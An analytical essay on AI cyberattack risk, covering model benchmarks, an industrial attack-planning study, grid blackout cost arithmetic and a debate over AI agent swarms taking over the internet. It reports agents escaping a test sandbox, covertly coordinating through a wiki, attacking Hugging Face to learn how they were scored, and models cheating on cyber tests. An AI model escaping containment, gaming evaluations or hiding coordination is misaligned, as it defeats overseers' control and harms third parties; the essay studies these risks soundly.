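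*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, argues that Mythos's abilities reflect steady progress. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had already exploited most of the known vulnerabilities it was tested on, and Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 zero-days. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. Newport also cited researchers who had found the same flaws as Mythos using small, cheap models, and one who noted that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features turned off.

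The point about Firefox is good, because an exploit that needs the victim's defenses off is far from elite. The experiments with small models are weaker evidence. Aisle, the company behind one of them, gave the models the flawed piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, according to its report, which a reader quoted in a comment on Newport's article. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding that piece in an entire operating system.

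The benchmark scores are also less reassuring than they look, because a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent cuts the failure rate by about half. If an attack had five independent steps, each as hard as a typical task on that benchmark, the chance of completing all five would rise from 13 to 40 percent.

AISI's first range test shows the same effect. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, moderately more than Opus 4.6's 16. But Mythos finished the whole attack three times and Opus never did, and an attacker who wants to take over a network cares mostly about finishing.

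Newport wanted to discount AI companies' claims until outsiders could check them, which was reasonable in April. AISI's results have since provided much of that outside checking. The later jump from Sol to Astra is even harder to call incremental. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 percent for Sol, a figure Alex Goryachev reported on his website. Astra also got into Zero Energy on every attempt, while Sol never did.

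### The Frenos study

The most alarming test of attacks on power and water systems came from Frenos, a security company. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models and three of the models produced successful attack plans in about 90 percent of attempts.

That figure comes from a smaller part of the study, 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan. If Frenos divided them equally, each model made 252. If the attempts were also independent, the margin of error around 90 percent would be about four points, so chance would be a minor concern. The nature of the task matters more. Frenos gave the models an objective and information about a possible target, and they had to plan the steps for reaching the objective but didn't have to carry them out.

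Models' ability to plan attacks is still worth testing. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that attackers have rarely had the years it takes to learn how an industry's equipment works. A model that can supply this knowledge removes one obstacle, but others can still stop an attack, as they did at the Mexican water utility where Claude's password guesses all failed.

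Real equipment adds further difficulties. In a test by the security firm Forescout, Claude helped researchers adapt an exploit for one model of industrial controller to work on another, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The researchers had to guide Claude heavily, and the work accidentally destroyed a device. The accident shows that an attacker can cause physical damage without controlling it. It also shows why a plan that seems correct may not have the intended effect on real equipment.

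The other scores in the Frenos study are puzzling. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent and the best American one in 5.2 percent. A low score could mean that a model didn't know enough, or that it knew how but refused. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests to find out, or tell whether the three models that scored about 90 percent are available to the public.

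The reported results compare the models with one another but not with people. If an engineer with a search engine could write an acceptable plan 80 percent of the time, a model that scores 90 percent would add little for attackers who have such an engineer. The same model would help most criminals a lot if they could write an acceptable plan only 5 percent of the time without it.

Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial systems, according to a press release in CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, so it gains when utilities worry about such attacks. That interest matters more because others can't repeat the test. But the company's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the setup was fairly simple and that better tools might have raised the scores. The study is decent evidence that some models can plan an industrial attack when someone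 describes the target, but very weak evidence about how often they could cause a blackout.

### From a test score to harm

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, a 2025 paper by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, argues that people often treat a high benchmark score as a measurement of danger. Assessing a risk normally means identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. It doesn't measure the damage or cover attackers' other reasons for using a model, such as lower costs, more victims at once, less need for skill or a better chance of avoiding detection.

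Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that AI writes convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of phishing attacks fell suddenly when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited the criminals, though they admit that attackers might have been slow to adopt the technology.

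Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models on 100 everyday technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90 percent of them, and the two best gave correct answers to slightly more than half. They judged the risk to be moderate, because this help sped up familiar methods but didn't enable complete novices to carry out an attack. That judgment is out of date, because the models were GPT-4 and others of its time. Their distinction between what models can do and what attackers do with them still holds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks only in the autumn of 2026, and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

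Critics of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach say nobody can predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so testers should track all of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. Both points seem right. Unlike a count of incidents, a test can reveal an ability before criminals use it, but it can't show when they will start using it.

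Tests also make attacks easier than they would be in a real company. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which could matter a great deal. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for Sol, but it scored only 52 percent at evading detection, compared with 51 percent for Sol. If that result holds on other tests, models are getting better at breaking in much faster than at staying hidden. But some models can already get past simpler defenses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models could alter malicious code until it got past the protections on the target machine.

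The testers also choose the target and usually let the model into the network, while a real attacker has to find a victim and get inside first. But real networks can be easier to attack than a range in other respects. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and plenty of companies don't. When AISI had models search a staging copy of its research platform for setup mistakes, the models helped its staff find several real ones in two weeks.

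Another difference is that AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards off. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI says it further restricts accounts it considers high-risk. This protection may not last long, because users can remove any safeguards from open-weight models, which AISI estimated in July 2026 were four to seven months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Mythos model from June on three new, better defended ranges, though neither finished AISI's hardest range.

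Halstead and Righetti worried about what lone hackers could do with a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos. Kimi is now such an equivalent on these three ranges. Their question remains open, because breaking into a simulated company is a different task from writing an elite exploit, and nobody has measured how many moderately skilled hackers could write one with Kimi's help.

### When a weak test understates ability

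Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is by stopping it too soon. AISI limited its puzzle tests to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare models over time. It allowed up to 100 million on its ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau.

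How well a model performs also depends on the software around it. AISI used simple software in its puzzle tests, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that attackers may build something better. Most tests also use one agent at a time, while hundreds of agents shared their discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face.

Cheating can make test results overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. AISI found that all five models it checked had tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. But criminals don't need a model to follow the intended route, so a tester who throws out every shortcut could miss some of the danger.

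### One try or ten?

Suppose an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98 percent. The same test result could therefore be reported as showing that the model usually fails or that it almost always gets in, depending on how many tries the attacker is assumed to have.

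The right figure depends partly on whether the tries are independent. If a target either has the necessary weakness or doesn't, ten tries will all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 33 percent. The figure also depends on how defenders respond to failed tries. If they notice half of them and shut the attacker out permanently, the chance of eventual success falls to about 49 percent.

| Assumption about the ten tries | Chance that at least one succeeds |
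|---|---|
| Independent, and nobody notices failures | 98% |
| One stage is impossible on a fifth of targets, and the other stages vary from try to try | 80% |
| Independent, but half of failures end the attack | 49% |
| Independent, but 90 percent of failures end the attack | 35% |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 33% |

Someone writing an exploit can work on a private copy of the software, where no defender will notice a failure. Retries take only time and computing power, so the 98 percent figure is closer to the truth for this attacker, unless the software has no flaw the model can use. For an intruder in a well-monitored power company, the figures nearer the bottom of the table are more realistic. A criminal who will take any victim can move on to another company after each failure, which makes the attempts more independent of each other and detection less of a setback. The expense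 is unlikely to stop any of these attackers, since ten median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost $1,680.

Dependence between targets helps an attacker who must breach ten particular ones together. If the attacker has one try at each target and a 33 percent chance of success each time, the chance of breaching all ten is 0.33¹⁰, or about one in 70,000, when the targets are independent. If all ten share the same setup, so that what works on one works on all, the chance is 33 percent. Several of the water utilities that attackers disrupted in July had similar setups. A test on one network can't show how many others share its weaknesses, and a catastrophic attack depends heavily on that number.

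### Results that would lower or raise concern

Another perfect score on ExploitBench or a set of puzzles should barely change anyone's estimate, because people on both sides now expect it. Testing models on networks with security staff who respond in real time would be much more informative. If a leading model attacked 20 different networks of this kind, with its safeguards off and a large budget, and never succeeded, a success rate above about 14 percent would be unlikely for similar networks. That result would be reassuring for well-defended companies, but less reassuring for small utilities that have no such staff.

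Concern should rise if models start getting through those defenses, particularly if their evasion scores climb well above 52 percent. It should also rise if a model solves several of Irregular's Elite challenges or writes what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit for software with its normal protections on. The same results from an open-weight model would be more worrying because no company could withdraw it.

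The most useful missing evidence would come from a large uplift trial with current models. Researchers could randomly assign moderately skilled hackers to work with or without an unrestricted model, give both groups ordinary tools and several months, and count how many in each produce a working exploit for a well-protected system. If the two groups did about equally well, there would be much less reason to worry that AI will let many more people launch a destructive worm. If a quarter succeeded with the model and almost nobody did without it, Halstead and Righetti's threshold would be met, regardless of benchmark results.

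## Could AI help cause a week-long blackout?

Public warnings about AI-enabled attacks often describe a power failure. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* begins with mass outages, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites a Russian attack on Ukraine's grid before warning that AI-enhanced attacks could be "even more devastating".

For a cyberattack to cause a blackout costing $100 billion, someone capable of attacking the grid has to want to do it, get into enough power companies, and stay hidden until they are ready. The failures then have to spread until tens of millions of people lose power, and engineers have to need days to restore it. Hackers have managed parts of this on a small scale, but nobody has come close to causing a blackout of the necessary size or duration.

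### The attacks on Ukraine

In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Allianz Commercial (2026) puts the outage at six hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes the attack as the first confirmed cyberattack on an electricity network to interrupt supply. A year later, hackers cut power to roughly a fifth of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* attributes both outages to a group the firm calls Electrum.

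The 2016 attackers also tried to disable protective devices, which would have put equipment at risk when the power came back, but this failed because of mistakes in their code. The attack was still a much smaller near miss than WannaCry, because it could have damaged equipment at only one substation.

Ukrainian crews restored the power by operating equipment by hand. Lohn calls human operators a "non-digital barrier" between attackers and physical effects. He warns that putting AI into more critical systems could make those systems easier to attack and slower to recover.

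Even in a rich city, an attack of this size would fall far short of a catastrophe. British researchers modeled an attack on London the size of the one in Ukraine and estimated that it would cost £20.6 million to £111.4 million, according to UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack*.

### How large would the blackout have to be?

Matthew van der Merwe estimates in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

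We can roughly check this claim by comparing person-days without power. A seven-day blackout affecting 100 million people would total 700 million person-days. In Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for at most a quarter of a day, which is at most about 56,000 person-days.

| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-days | How many times larger is the $100 billion case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
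| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 | Up to 6 hours | 56,000 | 12,000 |
| Kyiv, 2016 | About 600,000 | 1 hour | 25,000 | 28,000 |
| US and Canada, 2003 (accident) | 50 million | Up to 2 days | Up to 100 million | At least 7 |
| $100 billion attack | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 1 |

A customer is usually a household or business, so the number of Ukrainians affected in 2015 was probably higher than the number of customers. At 2.5 people per customer, the gap would be smaller but still about 5,000-fold.

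Van der Merwe's estimate of $100 billion over 700 million person-days comes to about $143 per person-day. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate implies a loss of a little more than half of normal output. The 2003 blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, or $40 to $200 per person-day, depending on whether the average outage was closer to one day or two. In today's money, that is about $70 to $360, a range that includes his estimate.

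### The Lloyd's scenario

The best-known account of a larger attack is *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, malware infects the control rooms of power plants in the northeastern United States, and nobody notices it until the attackers use it to damage 50 of almost 700 large generators. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power across fifteen states and Washington, DC.

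Fortune (2015) reported losses of $243 billion in a Lloyd's scenario with an outage of about four days, and about $1 trillion if the attackers damaged twice as many generators. The smaller figure is about $650 per person-day, more than four times van der Merwe's estimate. Much of the difference arises because Lloyd's counted supply-chain losses and long-term economic effects as well as damaged equipment and lost sales (Canadian Underwriter, 2015). In the middle version of the scenario, direct losses were $130 billion of the $544 billion total. If the share was the same in the smallest version, its direct losses were about $156 per person-day.

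The more each person-day without power costs, the fewer people an attacker would have to cut off to do the same damage. At $650 per person-day, cutting off 22 million people for a week would do $100 billion of damage. But at that rate the 2003 blackout should have cost at least $30 billion, so the lower figure fits that blackout better, at least as a rate for short outages. A week-long outage may cost more per day than a one-day outage, because food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel.

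Lloyd's assumptions about recovery are also debatable. Losing a tenth of the region's generating capacity shouldn't leave everyone without power for days, since the undamaged plants could restart. Lloyd's reasoned that power companies would hesitate to reconnect those plants before knowing what had caused the damage. The Colonial Pipeline Company showed similar caution in 2021, when it shut its fuel pipeline for about six days after ransomware hit its business computers, although the attackers hadn't touched the pipeline's controls. A power company would be under much more pressure to restart, because an outage could kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating.

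The scenario also assumes that the attackers manage the hardest part, which is targeting about 500 generators without anyone noticing. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that only 10 percent of the targeted generators had to fail, so the scenario's 50 failures imply about 500 targets. Lloyd's used the scenario to estimate losses, which didn't require showing that anyone could do this, and it states in a disclaimer that the report "does not predict any catastrophes". The "1 in 200" often attached to the scenario is a yearly standard that insurers use to plan for rare losses and isn't based on how often grids are attacked.

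### Two ways to keep the power off

Van der Merwe examined two ways to cause a $100 billion blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

Physical damage lasts longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, can take years to replace. But an attacker has to defeat the devices that protect such equipment in many places. In a 2007 US government test, researchers destroyed a generator by sending commands to its controls, but they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand, so the test didn't show that an intruder could get past the protections on dozens of machines.

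A cascade can start with far fewer failures. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so when a large plant or line drops out, the rest of the grid has to make up the difference. If this overloads other equipment, automatic devices disconnect it, which puts more strain on whatever is still running. A whole region can lose power within minutes. But disconnecting the equipment also protects it from damage, so engineers can usually restart the grid quickly. After Spain's grid collapsed in April 2025, most customers had power again by the next morning.

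To keep a cascading blackout going for a week, an attacker would have to interfere with the recovery repeatedly while investigators searched for them, which neither Ukrainian attack came close to doing.

Researchers also can't say with much confidence which failures would start a cascade. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have complained that many studies use artificial or outdated models of the grid, and that different simulation methods give conflicting results. A simulation in which an attack brings down the grid is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a real grid.

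### Why coordination may be the bottleneck

Van der Merwe thinks the limit on a grid attack is operational capacity, meaning the people, money, time and infrastructure an attacker can bring to one operation. He found no single technical bottleneck comparable to the exploit that a worm needs. The attackers need people who can break into company networks, people who understand the industrial equipment and people who know how power flows through a region. They must then combine this work at dozens to hundreds of targets.

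Needing many targets makes an attack harder mainly because it increases the risk that someone will notice. Attackers can make up for failed attempts by trying extra targets. Suppose an attacker needs 50 targets and has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each. If they try exactly 50, their chance of getting all of them is about 0.5 percent. If they try 60, their chance of getting at least 50 is about 97 percent, but each extra target is another place where someone could discover the operation.

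If each target has a 2 percent chance of discovering the intruder in time, and one discovery alerts all the others, an attacker with three targets has a 94 percent chance of staying hidden. With 50 targets the chance is 36 percent, and with 200 it is below 2 percent. The real numbers are unknown, and power companies don't always share warnings this well. But the calculation shows why experience with three Ukrainian companies is weak evidence about an attack on a hundred American ones.

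An attack on Poland in December 2025 is the best real test so far. Narezzi (2026) reports that the attackers targeted roughly 30 sites, including wind farms, solar installations and plants that supply both heat and power. Dragos attributes this attack to Electrum too. The power stayed on, and the prime minister said Poland had stopped the attack, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

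An already experienced group coordinated an attack on about 30 sites without causing a blackout, which suggests that coordination isn't the only obstacle. Small wind and solar sites may also supply too little power for their loss to bring down a national grid.

The spread of such sites could make a large attack harder. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that dispersing generation and batteries means an attacker must disrupt many more targets. That holds only if the sites are independent. If hundreds of batteries take instructions from the same control platform, an attacker may need to break into only that platform.

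Narezzi's company, Centrii, which sells security to energy companies, estimates that a coordinated attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion, Batteries International reported. If each day without power costs $143 per person, all 30 million people would have to lose power for nearly three days to reach the lower figure and about fifteen days to reach the higher one. The lower figure is much more believable, since the estimate includes no explanation of why engineers would need two weeks to restore power.

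### Could teams of AI agents do the coordinating?

If attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled people, AI agents might remove that limit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap agents would let technically sophisticated attackers who are short of human labor attack on a massive scale, even if few attempts succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already organized themselves without human direction.

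Agents could also save attackers time. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, Russian hackers spent a year and a half inside Ukraine's grid before a 30-minute strike. Longer preparation gives defenders more chances to find the intruder. In Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026), Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says AI agents can already scout networks without necessarily setting off alarms.

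These are good reasons to doubt that coordination will remain a bottleneck, but they don't show that it no longer is one. The attackers in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* want money, so when one victim resists they can try another. Someone attacking a grid has to disrupt particular companies at the same time, and a failed attempt at one can warn the others. The Hugging Face agents had a single target and lost their access within about three days. In Irregular's tests, Astra had also improved much less at evading detection than at breaking in. If agents add labor without adding stealth, an attacker may be able to target 100 power companies but still be caught after trying only a few.

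Researchers could test this directly by building realistic copies of 20 power companies with different equipment, each with defenders who share warnings with the others. Small teams of hackers, half of them using AI agents, would try to control as many companies as possible at once. If teams without agents controlled three and teams with agents controlled 15 or more, agents would be supplying the missing coordination. If agents only sped up the first few break-ins, and both kinds of team lost all their access once defenders spotted them, van der Merwe's bottleneck would remain. AISI's ranges simulate one company at a time, and Frenos asked models only for plans, so neither measures whether agents help attackers control many companies at once.

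The United States may eventually build suitable test beds. A bill introduced in February 2026 would authorize $100 million a year through 2030 for test beds that simulate grid-scale cyberattacks. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7696 Introduced* (2026) predicts substantial opposition to the cost.

Evidence could also come from a real attack. If a criminal group without state backing hit 30 energy sites at once, as the attackers in Poland did, that would be strong evidence that operational capacity had become easier to acquire, even if the attack caused no blackout.

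### Would a government do it?

Van der Merwe thinks that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack on the US grid, but that fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. If he is right, these states don't need better AI to carry out such an attack, so its effect on the risk from them is unclear.

In March 2026, Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026). He thought hackers had probably already entered the networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting "for a time and place of their choosing". We would see this unused access if deterrence were working, but also if the intruders had reached office computers and couldn't control the equipment.

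States are more willing to attack when they are already fighting. A blackout hit Caracas on January 3, 2026, while US forces were seizing Venezuela's president, and an article from Georgia Tech attributes it to a cyber operation. Venezuela could not retaliate in kind. The attack is therefore good evidence that governments will cut an enemy's electricity during a military operation, but poor evidence that one would do it to a nuclear-armed country in peacetime.

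Russia's war in Ukraine gives a different reason for doubt. Russia has hackers with experience attacking power grids, but it has attacked Ukraine's power supply mostly with missiles and drones. Power Magazine cites a count of 1,065 attacks on Ukrainian energy infrastructure through the end of 2024 and World Bank estimates of more than $20 billion in damage. If hackers could reliably black out a country for a week, Russia would have had strong reason to use them, so its reliance on missiles and drones suggests the task is hard even for a leading state. But Ukraine had years to prepare, and hacking may look more attractive against a distant country that an attacker can't easily bomb.

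Some researchers worry that AI could weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments may attack if they expect to remain anonymous. Suppose a government values the gain from an attack at $10 billion and expects retaliation to cost it $100 billion. It would expect a net gain only if it thought the chance of being identified was below 10 percent, so AI would have to hide the attacker very well.

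A panel of 49 experts took eleven months to conclude that Spain's blackout wasn't a cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*. But an attacker who kept interfering with the recovery for a week would make it obvious that the blackout was deliberate, and investigators would then suspect the few states capable of it. AI would weaken deterrence most by enabling more actors to carry out such an attack.

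A government might also choose a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of a state that wants to cut power to about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in losses without triggering "unequivocal retaliation". This assumption about motives is reasonable, and it implies that deterrence works better against a $100 billion attack than against a $2 billion one.

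*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorists and some criminals may fear retaliation less than states do. But these groups have much less operational capacity, so the danger would grow most if AI gave them the capacity that only states have now.

### Is $100 billion the right trigger?

Van der Merwe concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for that scenario. He argues that a model that could help low-skilled attackers do something so difficult would probably already pose more serious risks in other areas. He suggests that $10 billion attacks, which look "qualitatively easier", may be more useful as thresholds.

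The arithmetic supports his view that a $100 billion attack would be harder than a $10 billion one. At $143 per person-day without power, $10 billion in damage means 70 million lost person-days, such as 35 million people without power for two days. That is more than 1,000 times the size of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. But the 2003 blackout was about this large, and it happened by accident and nobody interfered with the recovery. An attacker might therefore only have to start a cascade to cause $10 billion in damage, but would also have to keep the power out to reach $100 billion.

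A trigger set at $100 billion could also come too late. A company waiting for evidence of $100 billion attacks would do nothing if models first made $10 billion attacks feasible. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is even higher, although its "Critical" level doesn't depend on evidence of damage.

His argument about other risks is weaker because it depends on the order in which AI acquires different abilities. A model might become very good at running industrial equipment and coordinating agents, while its safeguards or gaps in its training kept it from being equally dangerous elsewhere. A serious risk could then appear first in the grid. A lower threshold would lead a company to restrict its models more often, even for defenders who need them.

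Neither figure accounts for deaths. Lloyd's expected mortality to rise as health and safety systems failed, and a blackout during a severe cold spell could kill more than 50 people long before its cost reached $10 billion. Under a law like California's, which counts deaths and serious injuries separately from financial losses, the number of people without heat or medical equipment may matter more than the total cost.

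## Could AI agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Within days, security experts objected that he hadn't explained how this could happen. A month later, two Anthropic researchers published experiments that answer some of the objections.

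Amodei published the essay on September 12, so his forecast can't be proven wrong until the period he gave ends, between March and September 2027.

### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei gave two reasons for his worry. The first was that he thought AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. He accepted that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe.

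He also changed his mind about what to do. In January 2026, he had thought slowing AI down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

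His plan would first place outside evaluators inside each AI company, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI largely agreed with the essay and made the same commitment a few hours later.

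The plan makes more sense if Amodei thinks a takeover is unlikely than if he expects one. Someone who expected to lose the internet by September 2027 would be unlikely to start with evaluators and leave the rest to negotiation. But even a 5 percent chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would easily justify paying for evaluators. Amodei gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether he expects a takeover.

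In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed laws on testing, evaluators and the speed of AI progress, but again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Some critics think he asks for too little. Lifland (2026) replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal.

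### The argument in four premises

Amodei didn't set his argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked a company that nobody told them to attack.
2. Agents are improving so quickly that they will be far more capable within a year.
3. A more capable swarm could spread to computers all over the internet.
4. Nobody could remove it.

The evidence for the escape is good. Franzen reports that OpenAI's models escaped by finding an unknown vulnerability in the system meant to isolate them. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had also used a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki as a message board, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but their environment allowed a kind of web request that could edit the wiki.

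Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, gives a less alarming explanation in Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He argues that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". Agents that attack strangers are dangerous even if they are doing what they were trained to do, but Misra's explanation suggests that better test environments would prevent some of these attacks.

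Misra's point also exposes a gap in the argument. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how OpenAI was scoring them. A more capable swarm with the same aim might simply get that information faster. It would need another reason to seize computers everywhere, such as a need for more computing power or an instruction from a person. Amodei compared swarms with different abilities and similar misalignment, but he didn't explain why similar misalignment would lead to such a different goal.

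The premise about rapid improvement has held up well since he wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra reliably breaks into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, never managed. In February, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long in six months and 5.9 times as long in twelve.

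Nobody knows whether a swarm that can do tasks six times as long could take over the internet. Some of the necessary abilities may improve more slowly than others. A botnet has to evade detection to survive for months, and in tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra was only slightly better at this than Sol.

Most of the criticism concerns the other two premises, that the swarm could spread everywhere and that nobody could remove it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's claim "not a credible warning". Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Martin complained that Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that it was "magical thinking" to assume that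 an AI able to hack everything could therefore control everything.

Both objections are fair. An intruder can break into a computer but lose access the next day, or find that the computer controls nothing important. Amodei hadn't supported his claim, but it could still be true. Readers in September had to rely mostly on his judgment, which deserves more weight on what unreleased models can do than on how well internet providers and police would respond.

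In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. These views are compatible because the damage Madduluri describes would require controlling only a tiny part of the internet.

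AI agents may have tried something like this already. Franzen reports that researchers linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a site where programmers download code for their own software. RubyGems hadn't confirmed the link by mid-September, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the botnet Amodei described.

### Where would the AI run?

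Much of the dispute is about where an AI model could run. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that humans couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, put the chance of Anthropic's best models doing this at zero. According to Johnson, Tait reasoned that such models need extremely expensive machines that essentially exist only in data centers.

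Tait has a strong case against Coxon's scenario, although a model might copy itself from one data center to another. His argument is much weaker against Amodei's claim, because a model can attack other computers without moving to them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running on computing power OpenAI supplied. A model in a data center could also direct ordinary malware on millions of household devices, much as human criminals do.

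Four arrangements are possible, and defenders would have to stop each in a different way.

| Where the model runs | What spreads to the victims | Main obstacle | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's servers | Ordinary malicious software | The company can monitor its model | The company shuts off the model |
| Rented or hijacked data-center machines | Ordinary malicious software, perhaps with the model | Expensive, scarce hardware | Owners shut down the machines |
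| Hijacked household devices | Malicious software and the model | Only small, slow models fit | Providers and owners block or clean many devices |
| Nowhere, because it has already written the worm | An ordinary worm | Writing an elite exploit | Owners install patches, and networks block the worm |

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that AI swarms have a "leash" that botnets never had, because they need computing power. Companies can cut off attackers who use their models, and attackers who run open models have to pay for the computing. This is a good argument about attacks that a model has to keep directing. But someone has to notice the attack first, and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days before Hugging Face cut them off.

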